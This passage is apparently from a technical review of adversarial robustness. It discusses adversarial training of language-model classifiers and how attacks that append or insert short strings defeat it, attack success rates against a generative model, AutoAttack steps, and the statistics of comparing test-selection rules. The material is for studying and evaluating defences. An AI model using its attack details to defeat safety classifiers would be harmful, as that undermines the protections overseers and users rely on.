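Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested how far protection extends beyond the attack used in training. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. Their attacks add a short string of text to an input to change the model's answer. They measured how often the attacks succeeded on inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack.

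In each round of training, an attack on the current model added 200 new examples to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Performance on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

They then changed the attack. In the table, the strong attack uses the model's gradients to choose the added text.

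| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, text at the end | Weaker search method, text at the end | Well protected | Well protected |
| Random text at the end | Strong, text at the end | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% | Little benefit |
| Strong, text at the end | Strong, text inserted 90% of the way through | Slow improvement or none | Most of the protection remained |
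| Strong, text at the end | Strong, text at the start | Little protection | Little protection |

Training against a strong attack therefore protected models of every size from a weaker one. Larger models did better when the added text moved a little, but no model did well when it moved to the start. The result for text at the start comes from one training run per model, because that attack takes much more computation. As with KataGo, a change that hardly matters to a person defeated the defence.

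Larger size alone did not reliably make a model more robust. Before adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more total computation.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation spent on each side. If D is the amount spent on adversarial training and A is the amount an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, their results roughly follow

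A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the compute an attacker needs. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. Larger models started from a better position, and they suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues beyond the sizes they studied. The defender's position was worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

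*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports broader protection for a model that generates text. The researchers trained the model together with an attacker model that kept learning, then ran fresh attacks on it using three established methods. Two that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model. The third, the strong attack of Howe and colleagues, succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. These general methods were not designed around this defence, so the test was less demanding than the ones that defeated KataGo.

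## Why random selection can match targeted selection

Margin selection usually beat random selection on clean accuracy for ordinary images and texts. But random selection produced the most robust networks in a comparison with ten rules in adversarial training, and it came first most often when nearly the whole pool had shifted. Under fresh attacks on ordinarily trained networks, no rule consistently beat random selection. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none fits all of these results. Some have been proved for simple models, some have been measured on real networks, and some are still conjecture.

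### Selecting inputs doesn't add an attack to the training

Let S be the set of selected inputs. Ordinary training and adversarial training on S minimise different sums:

ordinary: min over θ of Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

adversarial: min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Both sums run over the inputs in S. The selection rule determines S, but it doesn't add the inner maximum to the first formula. However hard the selected inputs are, ordinary training minimizes the loss only at those exact inputs, not over the region around each one.

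For example, suppose a linear classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and predicts class A when the weighted sum is positive. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.1 can lower the sum by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0.

For example, a classifier might misclassify an input from class A by giving it a score of −0.1. A rule selects the input, someone labels it, and retraining raises its score to +0.3, which improves clean accuracy. But the sizes of the weights still add up to 10, so an attack can still lower the score by 1.0, to −0.7. The classifier still gets the input wrong under attack, and robust accuracy hasn't changed. Retraining would have to raise the score above 1.0 for the classifier to get the input right under attack.

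Greater confidence alone doesn't help either. Multiplying every weight by 4 raises the score from 0.3 to 1.2, but the attack can then lower it by 4.0. The largest change per feature that the input can withstand is the score divided by the total size of the weights, which is 0.3/10 = 0.03 before the multiplication and 1.2/40 = 0.03 after it.

This arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Guo and colleagues, for example, measured near-zero robust accuracy after ordinary training. Random selection matches the other rules in that setting because none of them makes the network robust.

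The example also suggests why uncertainty may be a poor guide within adversarial training. If two inputs have clean scores of 0.3 and 0.9, an uncertainty rule selects the first. But the second needs to gain only a little over 0.1 to withstand the attack, while the first needs 0.7. A rule that scores inputs before any attack can therefore rate nearly robust inputs as easy. This is a conjecture, since the comparison by Guo and colleagues doesn't separate it from other explanations.

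### Selection bias and how to correct it

A targeted selection also changes what the network is trained to do well. Let p(x) be the share of the pool made up of inputs of type x, q(x) their share of the selected set, and L(θ, x) the average loss on them. The expected losses are

pool: Σ p(x) L(θ, x)

selected set: Σ q(x) L(θ, x)

If the rule selects inputs of type x with probability s(x), and selects a share s̄ of the pool overall, then q(x) = p(x) s(x)/s̄. Multiplying each loss by an importance weight corrects the difference:

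w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = s̄/s(x)

Σ q(x) w(x) L(θ, x) = Σ p(x) L(θ, x)

*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) notes that random selection gives every input the same probability of being chosen, equal to the size of the selected set divided by the size of the pool. So s(x) = s̄ and every weight is 1. A particular random set may still differ from the pool by chance, but there is no systematic difference to correct.

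Suppose 80% of a pool is easy, with an average loss of 0.1, and 20% is hard, with an average loss of 1.5. The pool's expected loss is 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38. If a selection rule reverses the proportions, the expected loss on the selected set is 0.02 + 1.20 = 1.22, and most of the training is on hard inputs. Giving easy inputs a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and hard ones a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 returns the expected loss to 0.38.

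The correction reduces the effective sample size. With 100 labels, the 20 easy inputs now carry 80% of the total weight, and a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective size of about 31. The weighted set is therefore roughly as informative about the pool's average loss as 31 random inputs. Selecting only the top-scoring inputs is worse, because s(x) is then zero for every input below the cut-off and no weight can restore the missing inputs.

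These identities are exact, but they don't prove that bias harms the network. If a network could reach zero loss on every type of input, changing the proportions wouldn't change the best solution, as long as every type appeared in the selected set. Bias matters more when the network can't fit everything, which may be common in adversarial training. In the GAIRAT experiments, large networks failed to fit all the attacked images in 100 rounds. But *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a wide network that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack.

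Zhang and colleagues measured one form of bias directly. They used the network's accuracy on each selected set to estimate its accuracy on the whole test set. The table shows the errors in these estimates, in percentage points, across their 22 classification settings.

| Selection rule | Error in estimated accuracy | Average gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.97 | about 4.2 |
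| STD | 2.16 | about 2.5 |
| GD | 2.19 | 4.31 |
| KMNC | about 6.7 | 4.37 |
| DeepGini | 35.87 | 3.59 |
| DSA | 73.07 | −0.28 |

DSA was the most biased rule and had the poorest retraining result. But KMNC gained slightly more than random selection despite a larger error, and STD gained much less than random selection with almost the same error. Matching the pool's accuracy evidently isn't enough for a good retraining result, because a set can match it and still be unusual in other ways.

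A correlation between entropy bias and lower robustness led Guo and colleagues to design DRE. That correlation also fits this explanation, but EasyCore's selections are strongly biased and still succeed, which counts against it. The claim that bias itself causes the harm is therefore still a conjecture.

### Covering different kinds of mistake

Many inputs in a large pool resemble one another, so a small random sample can contain most of the kinds that matter. If a group makes up 5% of a large pool, a random sample of 50 contains 2.5 of its members on average. The probability of missing the group altogether is

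(1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 0.077

Random selection therefore includes the group about 92% of the time, even if no one knows the group exists. It does much worse with rare groups. A sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the pool.

A top-score rule does not guarantee this. Similar inputs tend to get similar scores, so if the network is uncertain about 1,000 foggy photographs, they could take all 50 labels. The first few would teach the network something about fog, and the rest might add little.

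Zhang and colleagues tested how much retraining a network on one kind of mistake helps with other kinds. They used a second network to extract features from inputs that the first had misclassified, and grouped inputs with similar features into clusters. They then retrained the original network on 85% of one cluster and tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. The table shows the average increase in accuracy, in percentage points, over three randomly chosen clusters per dataset.

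| Dataset | Same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67 | 21 |
| Udacity | 87 | 19 |
| AndroZoo | 81 | 32 |
| IMDb | 79 | 16 |

Repairs are partly local in the experiment: retraining a digit network on one cluster of its mistakes raised accuracy by about 67 points on that cluster and 21 points on the others. If the mistakes fell into five clusters of equal size, retraining on one would therefore raise accuracy on all the mistakes by about (67 + 4 × 21)/5 = 30 points. Spreading the same number of labels across all five clusters could do better if fewer labels from each were enough. The experiment didn't test this because it had no mixed set of the same size.

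Whether targeted rules choose too many similar mistakes depends on the data. For two of the networks, these are the average numbers of mistakes and clusters in the selected sets, with the gain from retraining in percentage points.

| Network | Selection rule | Mistakes | Clusters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, film reviews | Random selection | 21.25 | 4.00 | 0.85 |
| Linear, film reviews | DeepGini | 68.50 | 2.00 | 0.44 |
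| Linear, film reviews | DSA | 123.00 | 2.00 | −2.45 |
| LeNet-4, digits | Random selection | 4.50 | 1.25 | 2.60 |
| LeNet-4, digits | DeepGini | 62.25 | 8.00 | 2.04 |
| LeNet-4, digits | DSA | 78.50 | 12.75 | 1.99 |

On film reviews, DSA found nearly six times as many mistakes as random selection but only half as many clusters, as we would expect if many of those mistakes were redundant. On digits, DeepGini and DSA found far more clusters than random selection but gained less. Redundancy can't explain that result, but it may be partly because the researchers removed the selected mistakes from the test when measuring the gain.

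The cluster counts should also be read with some caution. For one Android network, Zhang and colleagues report that random selection yielded an average of 0.25 mistakes and 4.25 clusters, which is impossible if the clusters contain only mistakes from the selected set.

### Scores from a weak network

A selection rule is limited by the quality of the network that supplies its scores. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Beyond neural scaling laws* using perceptrons, which are linear two-class classifiers. One perceptron, the teacher, defines the correct labels. A second, the probe, trains briefly and ranks the inputs by their distance from its decision boundary. A third then trains from scratch on the inputs that the probe ranked hardest.

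The probe's boundary makes an angle with the true one, so an input on the probe's boundary may not be hard. If the angle is 20°, an input on the probe's boundary 5 units from where the two boundaries cross is 5 × sin 20° ≈ 1.7 units from the true boundary. The rule would select it for labeling as if it were ambiguous.

Sorscher and colleagues calculated how far this limits selection when the dataset is very large. At an angle of 10°, keeping less than 24% of the data does not reduce error further. At 20°, the limit is 46%. They derived these figures using a method from statistical physics that treats the probe as a random classifier at a given angle, and confirmed the predicted pattern in simulations.

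They also found the effect in a real network. On SVHN, they scored images with one ResNet18 trained for 4 rounds and another trained for 40. With the first network's scores, test error could fall no faster than a power of the dataset size, as with random data. The second network's scores removed this limit. This fits DeepGini's poor results on animal photographs with networks trained on few images.

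### Mislabelled inputs

Hard inputs can also be bad training examples. Sorscher and colleagues found odd outliers among the hardest ImageNet images, while the easiest were nearly alike. Their study didn't count wrong labels, but Liu and colleagues reported ambiguous and mislabelled images among the hardest in their work on adversarial training.

The effect of wrong labels on targeted selection depends on whether the selection score uses the label. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images have wrong labels, and a rule selects the 1,000 images with the highest loss on their given labels. If 150 of the mislabeled images are among those selected, 15% of the selected labels are wrong, compared with about 2% in a random set.

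DeepGini and entropy are calculated without the label. A clear picture of a cat mislabelled "dog" gets a low score from both, so neither rule would prioritise it. They could still favour blurred or ambiguous pictures, which annotators are more likely to label incorrectly. Wrong labels are therefore a plausible explanation for poor results from rules that use the loss, but only a conjecture for DeepGini and entropy.

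### Hard inputs help once there is enough data

Whether it is better to select hard or easy inputs depends partly on how much data there is. Sorscher and colleagues found, in a perceptron model, that keeping the hardest examples works better than random selection when the initial dataset is large relative to the number of weights. When the dataset is relatively small, keeping the hardest examples is worse than random selection, and keeping the easiest works best.

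One explanation is that easy examples show roughly where the classes lie, while hard ones determine the details of the boundary. A classifier that hasn't learned the rough layout can't make good use of the details. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same change from easy to hard examples, with difficulty measured by EL2N, the average distance between a network's output probabilities and the correct label early in training.

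With random data, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. If an engineer always keeps the hardest examples and discards a fixed share of the data, the error falls much faster at first but then slows to this same rate. To keep the error falling faster, the engineer has to keep a smaller share as the dataset grows.

In *DeepCore*, Guo, Zhao and Bai (2022) compared 15 selection rules with random selection on CIFAR-10. They are a different group from the one that studied adversarial training. They trained a new ResNet-18 on each selected set and repeated the process five times. Of the rules they tested, GraNd selects images with a large training gradient, and Graph Cut looks for a set that resembles the rest of the data without containing many images similar to one another. The table shows average clean accuracy (%).

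| Share of training set kept | Random selection | Entropy | Margin | GraNd | Graph Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.7 | 21.1 | 28.2 | 26.7 | 42.8 |
| 5% | 64.5 | 35.3 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 65.7 |
| 10% | 75.7 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 52.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 87.1 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| 30% | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 93.2 |

Random selection beat 12 of the 15 rules with 1% of the data and all of them with 20%. With 50% of the data, 10 rules beat random selection, but by at most 1.3 points.

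The targeted rules also used information that an engineer with an unlabelled pool wouldn't have. Their scores came from a network trained for ten rounds on the whole labelled dataset, and every method chose equal numbers from each class. The targeted rules still lost to random selection at small budgets, which is strong evidence against using them to train a new network on little data.

*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* says that random selection tends to be a poor choice when more than 90% of the data is discarded. The table supports this only for a rule like Graph Cut, which beat random selection by 6.1 points when 99% was discarded. Entropy and margin did far worse than random selection at that size. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, likewise reports that picking the most important examples does worse than random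 selection when little data remains.

The size of the deficit depends heavily on details of the experiment. With 20% of CIFAR-10, *Spanning Training Progress* (2024) reports 86.92% accuracy for random selection, almost the same as *DeepCore*. But for a rule that selects images the network repeatedly learns and forgets, it reports 61.94%, while *DeepCore* reports 86.6%. Forcing the classes to be equal in size may explain part of this difference.

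Training settings also affect the comparison. *Spanning Training Progress* reports that halving the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update, reduced the forgetting rule's deficit from 25 points to about 13. Smaller batches give a network more updates in the same number of rounds, so some of the original deficit probably came from too little training. *Rethinking Coreset Selection* found that random selection matched or beat existing methods when the training labels were probabilities instead of single classes.

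Most of these experiments train a network from scratch. Retraining starts with a network that already handles easy inputs well, so easy inputs aren't necessarily the best choice even when the labelling budget is small. Sorscher and colleagues took a network trained on a large version of ImageNet and continued its training on selected CIFAR-10 images. Training on only 10% of the images could match or exceed the accuracy from training on all of them. This result supports choosing hard inputs when retraining a strong network, at least for clean accuracy.

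### Robustness can require more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one. They studied two classes of inputs with d features each. Every input is its class average, θ* or −θ*, plus random noise in each feature. They set the noise level so that a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered inputs.

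If an attacker can change each feature by ε, the number of examples required for robustness is roughly

n ∝ ε²√d

This holds up to a factor of log d, once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4)/4. Going from 100 features to 10,000 at the same ε raises the number of examples needed for robust accuracy about tenfold, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. No training method can avoid this requirement in their model. With too few examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, about what a classifier would get by always predicting the same class.

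A classifier built from one example has very noisy weights. On an ordinary input, this noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the features. But an attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so the noisy weights all help the attack. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of √n.

The result depends on the data. In a second model of the data, where every feature is either −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to −1 or +1 needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, because rounding removes small changes. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is an easy case.

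Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs with real images. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. The wide CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images under attack reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) extends the result by proving that robust learning can also need more examples than standard learning when the classes are well separated. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, calls this difference the sample complexity gap and reviews ways to close it.

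*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that in the first model of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example is enough to learn a robust classifier, given enough unlabelled ones. Intuitively, the unlabelled inputs reveal the line on which the two class averages lie, and one label shows which end belongs to which class. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) cites several papers that found unlabelled data can give high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary training needs.

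These theorems assume that the examples are drawn at random, so they don't compare selection rules. But they make it plausible that robustness depends more on the amount of data than on which examples are chosen. In the adversarial training experiments of Guo and colleagues, using the whole training set gave at least 2 points more robust accuracy than using a random part of it, while none of the ten older selection rules ended ahead of random selection. Those networks trained only on the labelled images. Using the unlabelled images in the pool as well might improve robustness more than changing the selection rule, but no one has made that comparison yet.

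### When targeted selection wins

Targeted selection most clearly beats random selection when the aim is clean accuracy, the network is already fairly accurate, and it has had enough data to learn the basics. Most of margin's gains on ordinary images and texts came in this situation. Uncertainty rules also did well after a distribution shift when most of the pool still resembled the training data.

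The selected set must still cover the rest of the pool. Sorscher and colleagues found that every rule they tried on ImageNet made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy, so they had to enforce some balance. *Moderate Coreset* adds that the best range of scores changes with the situation, so a rule is worth checking on a small labelled sample before relying on it.

Targeted selection has a larger advantage when failures are rare. Random selection needs about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one example from a group that makes up 0.1% of the pool. A rule that raises the group's share of the selected set to 2% needs about 150. The rule must give the group high scores, though, and uncertainty rules may not when the network is confidently wrong. In that case people may have to search for failures themselves, as the contractors did with the story classifier.

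The improvement also has to be worth the computation. Zhang and colleagues timed the selection of 200 inputs in every setting of a dataset. Random selection averaged 0.06 seconds, DeepGini 52 seconds and KMNC about 63 minutes, but KMNC's gain from retraining was only about 0.2 points larger than random selection's. An hour of computation may still cost little compared with labeling if an expert has to label each input.

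Targeted selection must be combined with adversarial training to achieve robust accuracy, and the evidence supports selecting examples with different scores from the usual ones. EasyCore and gradient matching have both beaten random subsets in some experiments, although neither reduces the amount of labelling needed.

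## What an evaluation should include

Most evaluations of selection rules cover only a few of the conditions in which people use a trained network. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on choosing test inputs. Of these, 23 used the original test data, 11 used adversarial inputs and eight used corrupted inputs. Only two included a natural shift, such as data from a different source, and none included a label shift, which is a change in how common each class is. The papers also covered few types of data, with 23 using images, two using text and one using Android applications.

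These counts may overstate how much researchers know about robustness, because they don't separate stored adversarial examples from fresh attacks. Retraining has also received less attention than finding mistakes. Of the 14 rules that Zhang and colleagues compared with random selection, earlier studies had tested nine for finding mistakes and six for retraining.

### Inputs that mislead selection rules

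In *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built images to make selection rules fail. The figures below come from their 2023 preprint, *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested eight rules on five image datasets, with two networks for each.

The network classified some of the images correctly but with low confidence. On the ten-class datasets, this meant that the right class had a probability of at most 0.5 and a lead of at most 0.01 over the next class. The network misclassified other images with high confidence, giving a wrong class a probability above 0.95. To make these images, the researchers altered the contrast or brightness of ordinary test images or added blur or noise. They kept the versions closest to meeting these criteria and repeated the process for up to 200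 rounds. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05, or 0.5 on MNIST.

They added as many of these images to the pool as there were labels in the budget, which was at most 10% of the original test set. They then measured how many mistakes each rule found:

coverage = mistakes found / min(mistakes in the pool, labelling budget)

If a pool contains 400 mistakes and the budget is 1,000 labels, a rule that finds 300 of the mistakes has a coverage of 75%.

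Selecting the original images with the lowest top probability gave an average coverage of 70%, compared with 69% for DeepGini and 14% for random selection. After the researchers added images that the network classified correctly but with uncertainty, coverage fell to 9% for lowest top probability and 14% for DeepGini, while random selection hardly changed, at 13%. The best rule was ATS, which looks for varied patterns among the three highest probabilities and still had a coverage of 39%.

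The two uncertainty rules, DeepGini and lowest top probability, found almost none of the images that the model misclassified with high confidence. Random selection found 9% of them, because it labelled 9% of the pool. Only TestRank, which trains a second network to recognise likely mistakes, did better, at 14%. The uncertainty rules still found more mistakes in total than random selection, because the pool also contained mistakes made with low confidence.

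This is a harsh test, since an uncertainty rule could fill its whole selection with images that the network already classifies correctly, and few real pools would contain so many of them. The results are good evidence of how the rules can fail, but they don't show how often they would fail in use.

For retraining, Hu and colleagues split each pool in half, selected images from one half and tested the retrained network on the other. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with a 10% budget. These averages are corrected, because the preprint divided the total for ten networks by 11.

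| Selection rule | Original images | Correct but uncertain images added | Wrong but confident images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +1.79 | −1.06 | +0.59 |
| DeepGini | +4.45 | +0.32 | +2.52 |
| Lowest top probability | +4.30 | +0.44 | +2.51 |
| Dropout uncertainty | +4.33 | +0.66 | +2.48 |
| ATS | +3.02 | +0.99 | +2.33 |
| MCP | +2.84 | +0.99 | +2.27 |
| DSA | +2.55 | −1.43 | +0.35 |
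| PRIMA | +1.89 | −2.10 | +0.94 |
| TestRank | +1.49 | −2.05 | +0.81 |

PRIMA slightly alters the inputs and the network, then learns to rank inputs by how the predictions change. When the pool included images that the network classified correctly but with low confidence, PRIMA, TestRank and DSA all did worse than random selection. When it included images that the network classified wrongly but with high confidence, only DSA did worse than random, although Hu and colleagues list all three as worse in both cases.

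The losses in the middle column partly result from how the test images were chosen. The half used for testing also contained images that the original network had classified correctly but with low certainty. For each of these, the correct class scored only slightly higher than the next one, so almost any further training would change some of the predictions, and every change would be a new mistake. These images made up about 9% of the test half, so if retraining changed the predictions for a third of them, overall accuracy would fall by about 3 points.

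An evaluation that uses such images should report accuracy on them separately and include a network that receives the same amount of further training without new inputs.

### Clean, corrupted and shifted inputs

An evaluation should include clean inputs from the original source, to check whether retraining has reduced performance on them. In 2022, Hu and colleagues found large losses on original data when they retrained networks only on shifted inputs. A test on new data alone would have missed those losses.

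Tests on corrupted images measure the network's accuracy under noise, blur or bad weather when no one is trying to fool it. The usual score is the average accuracy over several types and strengths of corruption. Evaluators should also report each type separately, because a gain on noise can offset a loss on fog in the average. They should keep some types out of the retraining pool, or the test can't show whether the network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

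Testing on artificial corruptions can't replace testing on a natural shift, in which many features of the data change at once. A network that has learned to ignore artificial blur may still fail on images from a new camera. Zhang and colleagues tested natural shifts by mixing in inputs from a second dataset, for example road images from a different collection.

Label shift can reverse a conclusion even when the network's accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a malware detector correctly classifies 95% of harmless programs and 60% of malware before retraining, and 90% and 80% afterward.

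| Share of malware in the test | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 89% |
| 80% | 67% | 82% |

Retraining appears to lower accuracy by 2.5 points in the first test and raise it by 15 in the second. Reporting accuracy for each class removes the confusion. Label shift can also change how well a selection rule works. Zhang and colleagues retrained a film-review network on inputs chosen by LSA. Accuracy rose by 5.35 points when 80% of the reviews drawn for the shift were positive, but fell by 3.68 points when 80% were negative.

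Evaluators should test rare groups separately because these groups barely affect the average. If a group makes up 1% of the test set, a network that misclassifies every member loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. Evaluators should collect extra examples from any group for which errors would do serious harm. They should also measure robust accuracy separately for each group, since it can vary widely between classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found that many robust CIFAR-10 networks did especially badly on deer. It also found larger differences between classes with MART than with other methods of similar overall robustness.

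### Attacks on the retrained network

Testing on a stored adversarial set takes little compute and shows whether retraining has corrected known failures, although a network can pass this test and remain as easy to attack as before. The stored set also helps to check a fresh attack. If accuracy is higher under the fresh attack than on stored examples made from the same images with the same perturbation limit, the fresh attack has missed perturbations that fool the network. The evaluator should then count an image as broken if either the stored example or the fresh attack fools the network.

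For fresh attacks on images, AutoAttack is a sensible minimum. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up. The standard version runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each.
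3. FAB aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

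The attack in step 2 uses a version of the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this loss is

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_w is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For logits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −0.2. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves it at −0.2, so changing the scale of a network's outputs doesn't weaken this attack. The original evaluation of GAIRAT was vulnerable to such changes in scale.

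The standard version requires at least three classes, and the targeted version requires at least four, so evaluators need a different loss for a two-class malware detector. For text, they need attacks that replace words or letters.

RobustBench limits pixel changes to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation for each prediction, because standard attacks often fail on such networks even when they aren't robust. Retraining an ordinary image classifier on selected inputs introduces none of these features, so the standard attack is well suited to testing it.

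An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe one network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had broken many images that the gradient attacks missed, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the other three attacks have run.

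Tests should also include types and sizes of change that the network was not trained on, such as a small patch that the attacker can alter freely. For attacks within the same limit, evaluators should report the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under all of them, because average accuracy across attacks can overstate robustness. If one attack causes errors on 30 of 100 images and another causes errors on 30 different ones, the average is 70%, but the network classifies only 40 images correctly under both.

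Testing several attack sizes makes a comparison more informative, because networks that all score close to zero at 8/255 may score differently under smaller changes. A very large limit helps check the attack itself. At 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so if a ten-class network scores above 10% on balanced data, the attack is failing.

### Adaptive attacks

A network that scores well on AutoAttack still needs testing with attacks designed to exploit how it was trained. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist recommends such adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and checks that each attack has run long enough to stop improving.

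Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues cite later work by Tramèr and others, who broke many defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Tests by an independent attacker are therefore more convincing than tests by the designers alone. A report should also list the attacks that failed, as well as the one that did best.

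A selection rule changes the training data but not the network's architecture, which suggests some specific attacks. An attacker could start from changes that fooled the network before retraining, much as KataGo's attackers started from their earlier strategy. The attacker could also target classes or groups that the rule rarely selected, or push images towards classes that the network predicts more often after retraining.

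Evaluators should also check the attack software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets can make a model seem more robust than it is. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing versions of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best known result.

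### Comparing a rule with random selection

An evaluation should give every method the same amount of training and the same number of labels, including any used to tune a selection rule. If a rule uses 500 labels to choose its settings and 500 to retrain the network, it should be compared with random selection using 1,000 labels.

The selection method's settings must also be fixed before the test. Hu and colleagues give the example of CES, a method that chooses inputs for estimating a network's accuracy, and whose results depend on which of the network's layers it uses. With the second-last hidden layer, CES gave the best estimate in 44% of comparisons and random selection did in 38%. With the third-last layer, the figures were 34% and 39%. A researcher who picked the layer after seeing these results could report an advantage over random selection that a new user might not get.

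Random selection needs several draws because a single set may do well by luck. If a selection rule is no better than random, its result is like one more random draw. It has a 1/4 chance of beating all of three random draws, but only a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of beating all of 20. Zhang and colleagues used three draws, which is enough to smooth an average but too few to judge a small lead in a single setting.

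The selected inputs must not appear in the test set. Splitting the data before selection ensures this. Removing the selected inputs from the test set afterwards also does, but it penalises selection rules that find many mistakes. Altered copies of the same photograph should all go on the same side of the split.

Comparisons also need an adversarially trained network as a reference. If retraining raises robust accuracy from 0.2% to 2%, that is a tenfold increase but still far below the roughly 40% that Guo and colleagues obtained with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The reference should use the same data and network design where possible, since additional training data can raise both clean and robust accuracy.

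An evaluation should report both clean and robust accuracy, because an engineer needs both to decide whether the added robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinarily trained networks to the RobustBench comparison, which had included only robust ones. It reports that recent robust networks have come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

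### How many test inputs are enough

The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n independent test inputs is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a robust accuracy of 45%, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, with 500 inputs, and about 0.5 points with 10,000.

Suppose a network retrained on selected hard inputs scores 48% and one retrained on randomly selected inputs scores 45%. If the evaluator tests them on separate sets of inputs, the errors in both scores add to the uncertainty of the difference.

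| Inputs per network | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | −3.2 to +9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | +1.6 to +4.4 |

The gain measured on 500 test inputs is compatible with a real loss of 3 points, so it is weak evidence about which network is better. With 10,000 inputs, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which inputs were chosen.

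Testing both networks on the same inputs usually gives a more precise comparison, because only the inputs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 500 images, 33 survive attack only on the new network and 18 only on the old one. The net gain is 15 images, or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.8 points. If the networks instead disagree on 101 images, split 58 to 43, the gain is still 3 points but the interval includes zero. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of images that survive only on the new network and the number that survive only on the old one.

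None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, however large the test set. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to about 0.6 points. Reliably showing a 3-point gain requires both enough test inputs and repeated training.

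### The cost of testing and the choice of shifts

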